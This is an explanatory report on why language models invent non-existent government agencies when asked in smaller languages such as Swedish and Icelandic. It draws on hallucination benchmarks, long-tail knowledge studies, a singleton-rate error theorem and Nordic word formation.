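# Why language models invent government institutions in smaller languages

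## What an invented institution is, and what has been measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently. For example, when a user asks where to turn for help, a model may name a plausible agency or benefit programme that does not exist. In this report, an *invented institution* is an agency, office or public programme that a model presents as real but that has never existed. There are reasons to expect more of them in languages such as Swedish, Finnish or Icelandic than in English, though the evidence is indirect.

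In a constructed example, a woman in Sweden who cannot pay her bills asks a chatbot, in Swedish, who gives free advice about debt. The chatbot sends her to Skuldrådgivningsverket, "the Debt Advice Agency", which does not exist. In Sweden, municipalities give this advice, and people who want formal debt relief apply to Kronofogden, the national enforcement authority. She could not tell from the name that the agency is invented, because it follows the same pattern as the names of real agencies such as Skatteverket, which collects taxes, and Trafikverket, which looks after roads and railways.

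The example is constructed because brief searches in Swedish, Finnish, Danish, Icelandic, Hungarian and English turned up no documented case. Nobody has made the same search in Norwegian or the Baltic languages. In the nearest Nordic incident, Sweden's deputy prime minister Ebba Busch admitted using an invented quotation in a speech, according to The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025). The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the error is rare, since someone who looks for an agency and cannot find it has little reason to report it to a newspaper.

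### Errors that look similar

Chatbots make at least five other mistakes about public bodies that are easy to confuse with invention. One example in the table is real and recent, and the others are constructed. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* describes an Australian firm that received a false email address for a real tribunal, the New South Wales Industrial Relations Commission.

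| Error | Example answer | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Invented institution | "Skuldrådgivningsverket gives free debt advice." | No such agency has ever existed. |
| Real body, wrong task | "Apply to Skatteverket for housing allowance." | Skatteverket is the tax agency. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, pays the allowance. |
| Abolished or renamed body | "Report the damaged track to Banverket." | Banverket ran the railway network until 2010, when Trafikverket took over. |
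| Foreign body carried over in translation | "Complain about the shop to Federala handelskommissionen." | This is the US Federal Trade Commission with its name put into Swedish. |
| Real body, false contact details | "Email the Industrial Relations Commission at this address." | The commission exists and the address does not. |
| Real body, mistranslated name | "Apply to Svenska verkställighetsmyndigheten." | This is "Swedish Enforcement Authority" put back into Swedish word for word. The body's Swedish name is Kronofogden. |

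To count invented institutions, a researcher has to keep these cases apart, and checking each name against the official register, the state's list of its public bodies, is not enough. The body with the wrong task and the body with the false address both pass the check. The abolished agency, the American commission and the mistranslated Kronofogden all fail it, as Skuldrådgivningsverket does, although those three names refer to real organisations.

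It is sometimes hard to tell an invented institution from a garbled reference to a real one. Swedish municipalities offer a service called *budget- och skuldrådgivning*, "budget and debt advice", and Skuldrådgivningsverket could be read as a garbled reference to it. It still counts as invented, because the answer describes a national agency and no national agency of that kind has existed. Careful people could classify closer cases differently. A made-up ministry in a short story the user asked for does not count, since the model does not present it as real.

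### How a model comes to write a name

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole name is therefore a product. For a name of three tokens, in answer to a question *q*:

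P(name | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × P(t₃ | q, t₁, t₂)

Suppose the three tokens are *Skuld*, *rådgivnings* and *verket*. *Skuld* is a likely first token because the question was about debt. *Rådgivnings* is likely next because "debt advice" is an ordinary Swedish expression. The text now looks like the start of an agency's name, and many such names end in *verket*. Each token can be likely even if nobody has ever written the full name. The model can't look up the finished name unless the developer has connected it to a search engine or a database.

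Developers train a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It also affects how readily the model *abstains*, which means saying it does not know, or declining to name a specific body, instead of guessing.

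Researchers call a fluent, plausible falsehood from a model a *hallucination*. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question, although it had been asked to reply only if it knew the answer. The paper also shows mathematically that the training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. An invented agency therefore need not come from an error on a website.

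*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A *factuality* error is false about the world, as when a model puts the Eiffel Tower in London. A *faithfulness* error departs from a text the model was given, or contradicts the rest of the answer, as when a summary contains a claim that the original does not make. Skuldrådgivningsverket is a factuality error. If the woman had pasted in her municipality's web page and asked for a summary, the same name would have been a faithfulness error as well. Most of the multilingual evidence concerns faithfulness errors, which matter less here.

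Skatteverket is a *compound*, a single word made by joining other words, in this case *skatt* ("tax") and *verket* ("the agency"). The last part, the *head*, gives the kind of thing the word refers to, and the part before it, the *modifier*, narrows that down. Finnish forms Maahanmuuttovirasto, the name of its immigration agency, in the same way, with *virasto* ("agency") as the head, and Icelandic has Tryggingastofnun ("insurance institution"). English usually leaves a space between the parts. Models sometimes coin words that a language lacks, and *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) deals with invented Irish words in machine translation.

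### What makes a language "smaller"

A *smaller language* here is one with much less text in the training data than English, regardless of how rich the state is or how well it documents itself. Iceland is the clearest case. *Íslenska aðferðin*, published by the Icelandic government (Stjórnarráð Íslands), describes a country of about 400,000 people with a rich literary tradition and a language under pressure from English. In the foreword to the government's AI action plan, *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind* (2025), the responsible minister rates the population's education and digital skills as high by international standards. An Icelandic agency may well have a good website, but 400,000 people can write only a limited amount about it.

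Even a widely spoken language can be considered short of training text. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, put it in this category, along with Farsi. They report few hallucinations in Mandarin and many more in Hindi and Farsi, and attribute the difference to the large amount of good Mandarin training text. They did not vary the amount of text themselves, so this explanation is their interpretation.

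Size in this sense is a matter of degree. Thoresen and Smart rank English, German, Danish and Icelandic, in that order, from heavily to barely represented in training text.

### What researchers have measured

A study that counts invented institutions directly would be simple to design. Researchers could ask a model the same everyday questions in several languages, check every institution it names against the relevant country's register, review near matches by hand and report the share of invented names in each language. Searches in English, Swedish and Norwegian turned up no such study. It is therefore unknown how often models invent agencies in Swedish, or whether they do so more often than in English. Existing studies measure related errors.

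The languages Thoresen and Smart chose match the subject of this report most closely. They gave five models passages from Wikipedia together with questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage. To detect errors, they had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, turn correct answers into plausible false ones and mark the altered words. They used this material to train a classifier for each language, a smaller program that labels every token of an answer as supported or unsupported. They calculated the share of answers with at least one unsupported token.

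| Language | Four larger models (14, 12, 32 and 70 billion parameters) | Smallest model (0.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1–3% | 7% |
| German | 4–6% | 17% |
| Danish | 8–13% | 52% |
| Icelandic | 18–27% | 60% |

The order of the languages is the same for every model, and it fits the idea that scarce training text causes errors. But some of the gap may come from the classifier used to measure it. Thoresen and Smart warn that the classifier may raise more false alarms in smaller languages, where its training material is noisier. On test answers it mislabelled about one token in ten in both Danish and German, and they give no figure for Icelandic. Words in smaller languages also tend to break into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to flag something.

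A deeper difficulty in applying these numbers to agencies is that the models in this experiment were given a passage containing the right answer. If they did worse in Icelandic, a lack of facts about Iceland can hardly be the main reason, and weaker command of the language is a likelier one. The woman with the debts supplies no passage, so her chatbot has to rely on what it learned in training. Thoresen and Smart did not test that situation.

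The conversation study by Das and colleagues is less relevant and gives only weak support for any claim about factual errors in smaller languages. They used GPT-3.5 to translate English small talk into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, and examined how six models replied. Many of the errors they describe are irrelevant replies. When asked in Hindi how old its children were, GPT-3.5 said it would be happy to help with the question, which is a poor answer but not an invented fact. The scores also don't always match the study's conclusion. On a measure of whether replies are consistent in meaning, GPT-3.5 scored 27 in Mandarin and 55 in Hindi on one of the two sets of conversations, the reverse of the reported pattern.

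*So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) is a preliminary analysis of question answering in Armenian and Burmese that combines automatic scores with human checking. It too covers hallucination in general and does not count invented institutions.

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) tests knowledge closer to the kind involved here. Kunz wrote questions by hand about people and events connected with Sweden, many of them hardly covered in the international media, and supplied English translations. The questions measure whether a model can recall such facts without help. They also measure *cross-lingual consistency*, which is how often a model that answers a question correctly in one language also does so in another. A model that cannot recall a Swedish politician may also fail to recall a Swedish agency.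 But a wrong answer about a politician could name another real person, name nobody, or invent someone, and a recall score does not distinguish between these errors.

The largest study of names that refer to nothing, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), is in English. Jung and Gonen built 62,411 such terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. For events, they joined a frequent pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer and more specific element, such as "Wagner". They kept only combinations that never occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. This method resembles the way a compound joins a common head to a specific modifier, but the categories do not include public agencies.

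Jung and Gonen then asked models about the names, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the question. The six models they ran on the full set treated the thing as real in 16.2% of cases on average when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what the name meant. The differences between models were even larger, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B across all the questions. A low rate can have a downside, because some of the cautious models were also more inclined to abstain on things that do exist.

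In this test the user supplies the false name and the model has to reject it. The model came up with Skuldrådgivningsverket itself, and a model could be good at rejecting false names but still invent them, or the reverse. The test is closer to what would happen if the woman went back and asked where the agency has its office. She would be assuming that the agency exists, and the models did worse on questions of this sort.

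Jung and Gonen also compared made-up names with rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate of abstention on non-existent names correlated with the rate on rare names (0.78) much more than with the rate on common names (0.31). Models therefore treat a name that barely appears in the training text much like a non-existent one when they answer or abstain. Nobody has tested whether this carries over to public bodies, but if it does, a model may have trouble telling a small Icelandic agency from an invented one.

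### Four explanations

Invented institutions have four proposed explanations, and more than one may be true. The first is that the agencies of small countries are rare in the training text, so the model has had little chance to learn which ones exist. The second is that a language that builds agency names from a few familiar head words gives the model the parts for a convincing new one. The third is that the model learned the right name, perhaps in English, but fails to retrieve it when asked in Swedish, or fails to recognize that it does not know. The fourth is that training and testing reward an answer over "I don't know", so the model names an agency when it should name none.

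## First explanation: small countries' agencies are rare in the training text

Language models learn a fact more reliably when it appears more often in their training text. Skatteverket, the Swedish tax agency, appears in news reports, tax guides, forum threads and job advertisements, so a model has thousands of chances to learn what the agency does. Fastighetsmäklarinspektionen, which supervises estate agents, appears in far fewer places, as do most public bodies.

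The problem is worse in small countries because the number of agencies does not shrink in proportion to population. Iceland needs a tax office, a food inspectorate and a body that pays pensions, just as the United States does. The United States has roughly 850 times as many people but nowhere near 850 times as many federal agencies, so each Icelandic agency has far fewer people to write about it.

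According to the first explanation, most Icelandic agencies are mentioned very rarely in the training text, so when someone asks which of them handles a problem, the model produces a name that resembles the ones in that text. Researchers call the many people, bodies and facts that each get only a few mentions the *long tail* of the training text. If the explanation is right, a model should answer questions about a fact more accurately when more training documents contain it, and less accurately if those documents are removed.

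### Counting the documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested both predictions on English trivia. They ran software over 2.1 terabytes of public training text to tag the people, places and things that each document mentions. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

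The count of matching documents is rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read those documents for 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions don't seem to be inherently harder.

To test whether having relevant documents in the training text makes a model more accurate, the team trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice. The second time, they left out every document relevant to a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

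In a smaller result from the same work, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the two names did not predict accuracy on questions where the names appeared together in fewer than five documents. If the same holds for public bodies, a model needs text that connects an agency with its task. It could be trained on many lists of Swedish agencies that include Fastighetsmäklarinspektionen and still fail to name it when someone wants to complain about an estate agent.

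Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 English questions of sixteen kinds, such as who wrote a given book or directed a given film. They used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often the subject appears in training text. The davinci-003 version of GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 whose pages had the fewest views. GPT-Neo, with 6 billion parameters, answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so the much larger GPT-3 did only slightly better on the least popular subjects.

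Popularity mattered more for some kinds of question than others, and made no visible difference when the question was which country something belongs to, because a model can often guess the country from the name. Questions about agencies are partly like this. "Who inspects estate agents?" comes close to containing the Swedish name, since *fastighetsmäklare* means "estate agent" and *inspektionen* means "the inspectorate". A model could therefore answer correctly without having learned the fact, which the rarity explanation alone does not account for.

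### Rare facts in current models

Those experiments used English questions and models that are now obsolete, but newer models still do worse on obscure subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored longer texts by how much of their content was true. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on well-known subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure ones. The subject's location made no clear difference. So a small country is probably at a disadvantage only to the extent that people write less about it.

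*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes a case that looks much like an invented agency. For three years, Li and a few colleagues had asked each new model about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o had learned that the contest existed but invented names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. A model may likewise have learned that Sweden has some public body for people in debt without having learned its name. This is only one anecdote, but unlike most of the evidence, it concerns invented names.

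Li also tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they had improved greatly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store a fact such as the year a museum was founded. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

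If Li is right, a small model that runs on a phone or on a municipality's own computers will not soon learn Iceland's minor agencies. Kandpal and colleagues had been pessimistic about large models too. They extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about 600,000 times as many as the largest open model Li tested, to match people on facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents. But that figure depends on BLOOM's training and assumes that the trend continues unchanged far beyond the measured range, so it is a poor guide to what current models can recall.

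*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the simple version of this explanation. The study separated facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but fails to produce. To test storage, Calderon and colleagues gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it supply the missing name or date. They then asked about the same fact in ordinary questions, without that text.

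| Gemini 3 Pro, answering without extended reasoning | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts it had stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts it could also recall when asked | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Gemini had stored nearly all of the rare facts, and rarity mostly made them harder to recall. For a model of this size, then, most errors on these facts are failures to recall a name the model had already learned.

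Smaller models more often have not stored the fact at all. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines false answers that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave with at least 95% confidence, and its results fit this pattern. On common facts, the first token of the right answer typically came fifth or sixth in the model's ranking of possible tokens. On the rarer facts of PopQA, its median rank was 16 for Qwen-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B, and Mistral-7B ranked it outside the top hundred in over a third of cases. A model that ranks the right answer this low has little chance of producing the agency's name, however the question is worded.

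It is uncertain how far the result for Gemini applies to public bodies. Every fact in that test came from Wikipedia, whose contents Calderon and colleagues describe as relatively prominent. Many Icelandic public bodies have no English Wikipedia page, and some may have no page in any language. Nobody has tested whether a large model has stored their names.

### The arbitrary-facts theorem

In the experiments, models make more errors on rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a minimum error rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. The theorem applies to a simplified world in which every question has a single correct answer and nothing about the question helps to predict it. Birthdays are the standard example. The table defines the symbols and gives assumed values for a worked example about agencies.

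| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | A prompt, here a question | "Which agency handles debt relief?" |
| R_c | The response set, which contains every plausible specific answer to *c* | One right name and 200 wrong ones |
| a_c | The correct answer, a random member of R_c | Kronofogden |
| E_c | The errors, meaning everything in R_c except a_c | The 200 wrong names |
| min\|E_c\| | The number of errors for whichever question has the fewest | 200 |
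| N | The number of training examples, each a question with a response | 10⁸ |
| sr | The *singleton rate* | 0.30 |
| δ | The model's miscalibration, explained below | Left open |
| err | The probability that the model's response is an error | To find |

"I don't know" is always allowed and never counts as an error. In the training data, each question has its own fixed probability of being answered correctly, and otherwise the response is "I don't know".

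A singleton is a question that is answered exactly once in the training data. Suppose that, of ten training examples, five state who collects taxes, three state who grants debt relief, one states who inspects estate agents and one states who licenses taxis. The questions about estate agents and taxis are singletons, so the singleton rate, which is their share of the training examples, is 2/10, or 0.2.

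With probability at least 99%, any method of training produces a base model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The reasoning rests on the Good–Turing estimate, an older idea of Alan Turing's that linguists also use to measure how readily a pattern yields new words. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be one the sample does not contain. If 30% of the training examples answer a question that no other example answers, then about 30% of the time the next answered question would be one that the training data never answered.

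A base model imitates its training text, so it will tend to answer these unfamiliar questions about as often as that text answers similar ones. But it has no information about the answers, so when it guesses among 201 equally likely candidates, it will be wrong 200 times out of 201. Its error rate is therefore close to the singleton rate.

The last three terms are corrections. With 200 wrong names, 2/min|E_c| is 0.01. The natural logarithm of 10⁸ is about 18.4, so 35 + 6 ln N is about 145.5. Dividing by √N, which is 10,000, gives 0.0146. The bound becomes

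err ≥ 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.275 − δ

If δ is zero, the model names the wrong agency at least 27.5% of the time. The theorem also guarantees that some efficient training method achieves δ = 0 with an error rate of at most

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E_c| is the largest number of errors for any question. With 200 errors for every question, this comes to just under 0.30. The lowest error rate open to a calibrated model therefore lies between 27.5% and 30%, which leaves little room for clever engineering. These figures only illustrate the formula. No one has measured the singleton rate for agencies in any language.

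The remaining term, δ, concerns *calibration*, the match between a model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. It covers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E_c|, here 1 in 200. δ is the difference between how often these answers occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training distribution. Ordinary next-token training pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

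### How well agencies fit the theorem

The theorem covers base models, but the woman with the debts is using an assistant, and post-training can change how readily a model answers. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. The theorem allows this, so a developer willing to give up calibration can have fewer errors. The bound therefore explains how wrong names arise, but it does not show that they have to remain in a finished chatbot.

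The theorem also counts more than invented institutions as errors. Many of the 200 wrong names would be real agencies that do something else. Sending someone to Skatteverket, a real agency, for housing allowance counts towards the 27.5%, and so does naming the invented Skuldrådgivningsverket, because the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

The theorem may guarantee nothing for the smallest languages, because the correction grows as N shrinks. N counts the training examples for whichever set of questions one wants to draw a conclusion about. A hundred million may be reasonable for questions about public bodies throughout the world, but the number for Icelandic agencies alone must be far smaller. At 100,000 examples the correction is 0.33, which is more than the whole singleton rate in the example, so the bound falls below zero. The reasoning about unfamiliar questions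 still applies even then.

The theorem's most important assumption for this subject is that the answers are random. That is reasonable for birthdays, but agency names are partly predictable, which can help or hurt a model. A model that has never processed the name Fastighetsmäklarinspektionen has a fair chance of assembling it correctly from the Swedish words for "estate agent" and "inspectorate", and each such success brings the error rate below what the theorem would give. For debt advice, the same method produces Skuldrådgivningsverket, an agency that does not exist. The theorem also treats all wrong answers as equally likely, although some wrong Swedish names are much likelier than others. It can therefore suggest how often a model will be wrong, but not why the wrong answers look so much like the names of real agencies.

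*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the link between false statements and the singleton rate. Very simple models were trained on facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. These models choose each item based only on the one before it. As the share of singletons in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. A typical false statement joins a real actor and a real film to a director who did not make it, just as the name Skuldrådgivningsverket falsely combines real parts.

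Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformer models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 made-up biographies. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer false statements, but the size of the effect varied so much across models and datasets that they rely only on its direction. So even if somebody measured the singleton rate for Icelandic agencies, we couldn't use it to calculate how many names a model would get wrong.

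Their last experiment shows that the rate of false statements depends on more than the singleton rate. They repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each towards the end of training, which makes the model overconfident about those examples. The smallest T5 model then produced about 40% fewer false statements, with the singleton rate unchanged. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. All these models are very small by current standards, and the biographies are much more regular than text on the web.

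### Evidence from smaller languages

So far, "rare" has meant that few documents contain the fact. For a smaller language, the model has also been trained on less text of any kind. These two kinds of scarcity usually occur together, and much of the evidence does not separate their effects.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B, an open model with searchable training text, on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. They counted how many training documents contained both parts of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris" in the relevant language. Across all the languages together, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a right answer. On this evidence, frequency has much the same effect in Ukrainian as in English.

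Frequency predicted individual answers less well in some languages. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This cutoff classified 72 to 84% of the answers correctly in English and the languages with other scripts, but only 60 to 64% in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. In Catalan, the model got 384 facts right that fell below the cutoff. Liu and colleagues think facts learned in English carry over to languages that share its alphabet, although shared spellings such as "Paris" also make the counts less exact.

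The Nordic and Baltic languages also use the Latin alphabet, so they might benefit in the same way, but the benefit may be small for agencies. The transfer was mostly limited to certain kinds of fact that involve proper names, and a name like "Paris" hardly changes between languages. A model that has learned about the "Swedish Enforcement Authority" in English can't use that spelling to produce the Swedish name, Kronofogden.

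Thoresen and Smart gave the models the right answer, so the gap they found between Icelandic and English concerns command of the language. For the four larger models, the classifier flagged 15 to 20% of all Icelandic tokens and 1 to 2% of English ones. Icelandic words break into more tokens, but longer answers alone would not raise the percentage flagged. False alarms still could, since fragments of Icelandic words may well be harder to classify correctly.

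Among the largest models tested, size did not reliably help. On Icelandic, the model with 70 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 32 billion. Nobody has repeated the test on the much stronger models that most people now use.

Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages*, come closer to separating the two kinds of scarcity. They took 550 multiple-choice questions from Lithuanian history exams and used software to translate them into eight other languages. Some questions concern Lithuania and the rest concern history in general, so topic and language can be varied separately. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

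| Model | Lithuania, asked in Lithuanian | Lithuania, asked in English | General history, asked in Lithuanian | General history, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 90% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 78% | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 64% | 49% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 57% | 63% | 74% |

For the two models with about 70 billion parameters, the topic mattered more than the language. They lost 7 to 13 percentage points when the question was about Lithuania, and at most 6 when it was in Lithuanian. This fits the idea that facts about a small country are rare in all the text a model learns from. The small models lost points for both reasons, and Qwen2.5 7B lost 34 points on general history because the question was in Lithuanian.

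GPT-4o, already an old model, was barely affected by either. This suggests that a strong model can know a small country well, but school history is a favourable case because textbooks, encyclopedias and exam guides all repeat the same events. Nobody repeats facts about the body that inspects estate agents in this way. Kostiuk and colleagues did not count training documents, so the national questions may also be harder for some other reason. Native speakers approved only 77% of the translations they checked. Picking the right answer from four options is also easier than producing a name unaided, and it gives the model no chance to invent one.

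### From not knowing to inventing

Rarity can explain why a model has not learned which agency handles debt advice, but not why it names one anyway. A person who had read as little about Swedish public administration would probably say they didn't know.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) reports how much models can state about things of low, middling and high popularity, and how much of what they state is true. It measures popularity by the number of entries about a thing in Wikidata, an open database of facts. Rarity reduced accuracy much more in one model than in another. GPT-5.4 mostly just stated fewer facts about less popular things. It produced 39% of the recorded facts about the most popular group and 24% for the least popular, while the share of its statements that were correct fell only from 79% to 76%. The accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2's statements fell from 63% to 51%.

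*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks models difficult factual questions from professional fields. It defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave a false answer to about half of all the questions (0.61 × 0.81 ≈ 0.49). Claude 4.5 Haiku knew much less, with 16% correct, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave a false answer to only about 22% of the questions.

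Leading models know considerably more than they did in November 2025, when GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 39%. Claude Fable 5.1 now leads with 68%. This is hard to reconcile with Li's finding that rare knowledge depends on a model's size and not its date, unless the newer models are also much larger, and their developers do not disclose their size. Either way, leading models lack fewer facts than before, so they should invent fewer agencies if ignorance is the main cause. The leaderboard's questions do not cover the public bodies of small countries, however, so it is unclear how much models' knowledge of them has improved.

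How often models guess has changed separately from how much they know. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate counts only questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it fell because Astra declined to answer far more of them, not because it knew more.

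## Second explanation: word formation supplies a convincing name

A model that has never learned who gives free debt advice in Sweden may get the false name Skuldrådgivningsverket from Swedish word formation, since heads such as *-verket* combine with almost any modifier. On this account, the model lacks the right name because that name is rare, and the false one sounds right because the word-formation pattern is *productive*, meaning that it easily yields new words.

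A brief search found no one who proposes this explanation for invented public bodies. It is a hypothesis that combines linguistics with studies of other invented words and names, and none of those studies covered public bodies.

### How agencies get their names

Most Swedish agencies, like Skatteverket, have names that describe their task. Konsumentverket is "the consumer agency" and Kemikalieinspektionen "the chemicals inspectorate". Socialstyrelsen, "the social board", sets standards for health care and social services. *Myndigheter A till Ö*, an alphabetical list of state bodies from Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, includes 23 names ending in *-verket*, 19 in *-myndigheten* ("the authority") and six in *-inspektionen*. Many modifiers take a linking *s*, as in Läkemedelsverket, the medicines agency, from *läkemedel* ("medicine"), and Skuldrådgivningsverket correctly has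 one too.

An agency's task seldom determines the head of its name, so even someone who knew every task and every head would have to learn which ones go together. The food agency is a *verk*, the chemicals and gambling agencies are each an *inspektion*, the pensions agency is a *myndighet* and the forest agency is a *styrelse*. Schools have two agencies, Skolverket and Skolinspektionen.

Some names follow other patterns. Twelve on the list begin with *Myndigheten för*, "the authority for", such as Myndigheten för digital förvaltning, which deals with digital government. Others preserve old titles. Kronofogden, the authority that grants debt relief, means "the crown bailiff", a name that cannot be formed from the Swedish word for debt. A name built on the regular pattern would therefore not direct the woman who cannot pay her bills to Kronofogden, the one national authority that handles debt.

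Other Nordic languages build agency names in the same way, as the food authorities of four countries show.

| Language | Food authority | Modifier | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | Livsmedelsverket | *livsmedel*, "foodstuffs" | *-verket*, "the agency" |
| Norwegian | Mattilsynet | *mat*, "food" | *-tilsynet*, "the inspectorate" |
| Finnish | Ruokavirasto | *ruoka*, "food" | *-virasto*, "agency" |
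| Icelandic | Matvælastofnun | *matvæli*, "foodstuffs" | *-stofnun*, "institution" |

BDO's *Statskartet 2023* (2023), a consultancy's chart of the Norwegian state, includes Mattilsynet. Sikt's *Administrative units under forms of affiliation*, part of a Norwegian database of public administration, gives its English name as "Norwegian Food Safety Authority", which uses four words and adds the idea of safety. A word-for-word Swedish translation of the Norwegian name would be Mattillsynet, which reads like the name of a Swedish agency, but Sweden has no agency with that name.

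### Sixty names

The grid below combines ten modifiers with six heads, and all sixty results are well-formed Swedish names. Nine of the modifiers come from agencies on the audit office's list, and the tenth from the constructed example about debt advice. "Listed" means the full name is on the list.

| Modifier | -verket (agency) | -myndigheten (authority) | -inspektionen (inspectorate) | -styrelsen (board) | -nämnden (committee) | -rådet (council) |
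|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skatte- (tax) | listed | former | – | – | – | – |
| Konsument- (consumer) | listed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kemikalie- (chemicals) | – | – | listed | – | – | – |
| Social- (social) | – | – | – | listed | municipal | – |
| Vetenskaps- (science) | – | – | – | – | – | listed |
| Spel- (gambling) | – | – | listed | – | – | – |
| Rymd- (space) | – | – | – | listed | – | – |
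| Konstnärs- (artists) | – | – | – | – | listed | – |
| Val- (elections) | – | listed | – | – | municipal | – |
| Skuldrådgivnings- (debt advice) | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Nine of the sixty names are on the audit office's list of state bodies, and at least three others are not invented. Socialnämnden and Valnämnden are municipal committees, so they are not on a list of state bodies. Skattemyndigheten was the name of the regional tax authorities, which merged into Skatteverket in 2004, according to WordDisk's *Swedish Tax Agency*. That leaves at most 48 invented names. There may be fewer, because the list is not the official register and some older or local body may have had one of these names.

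A grid that covered everything people ask about would have a smaller share of real names, because nine of the ten modifiers in this one were certain to form a real name with one of the heads. When no national agency performs a task, as with debt advice, all six names are false.

Jung and Gonen combined parts of English names and technical terms on a much larger scale. They made 109,573 combinations, then removed the 31,001 (28.3%) that already occurred in their collection of documents. Guessing from familiar parts therefore sometimes works, as it can for Fastighetsmäklarinspektionen, and this may be one reason models still do it after training.

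They also found that models were slightly more likely to treat a made-up name as real when a language model rated it as more probable text, or when it closely resembled the real name behind it. The correlations were weak, at 0.19 and 0.21, but were in the same direction in all seven models. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that models are less likely to reject a well-formed name. However, the names were in English and came from the user, not the model.

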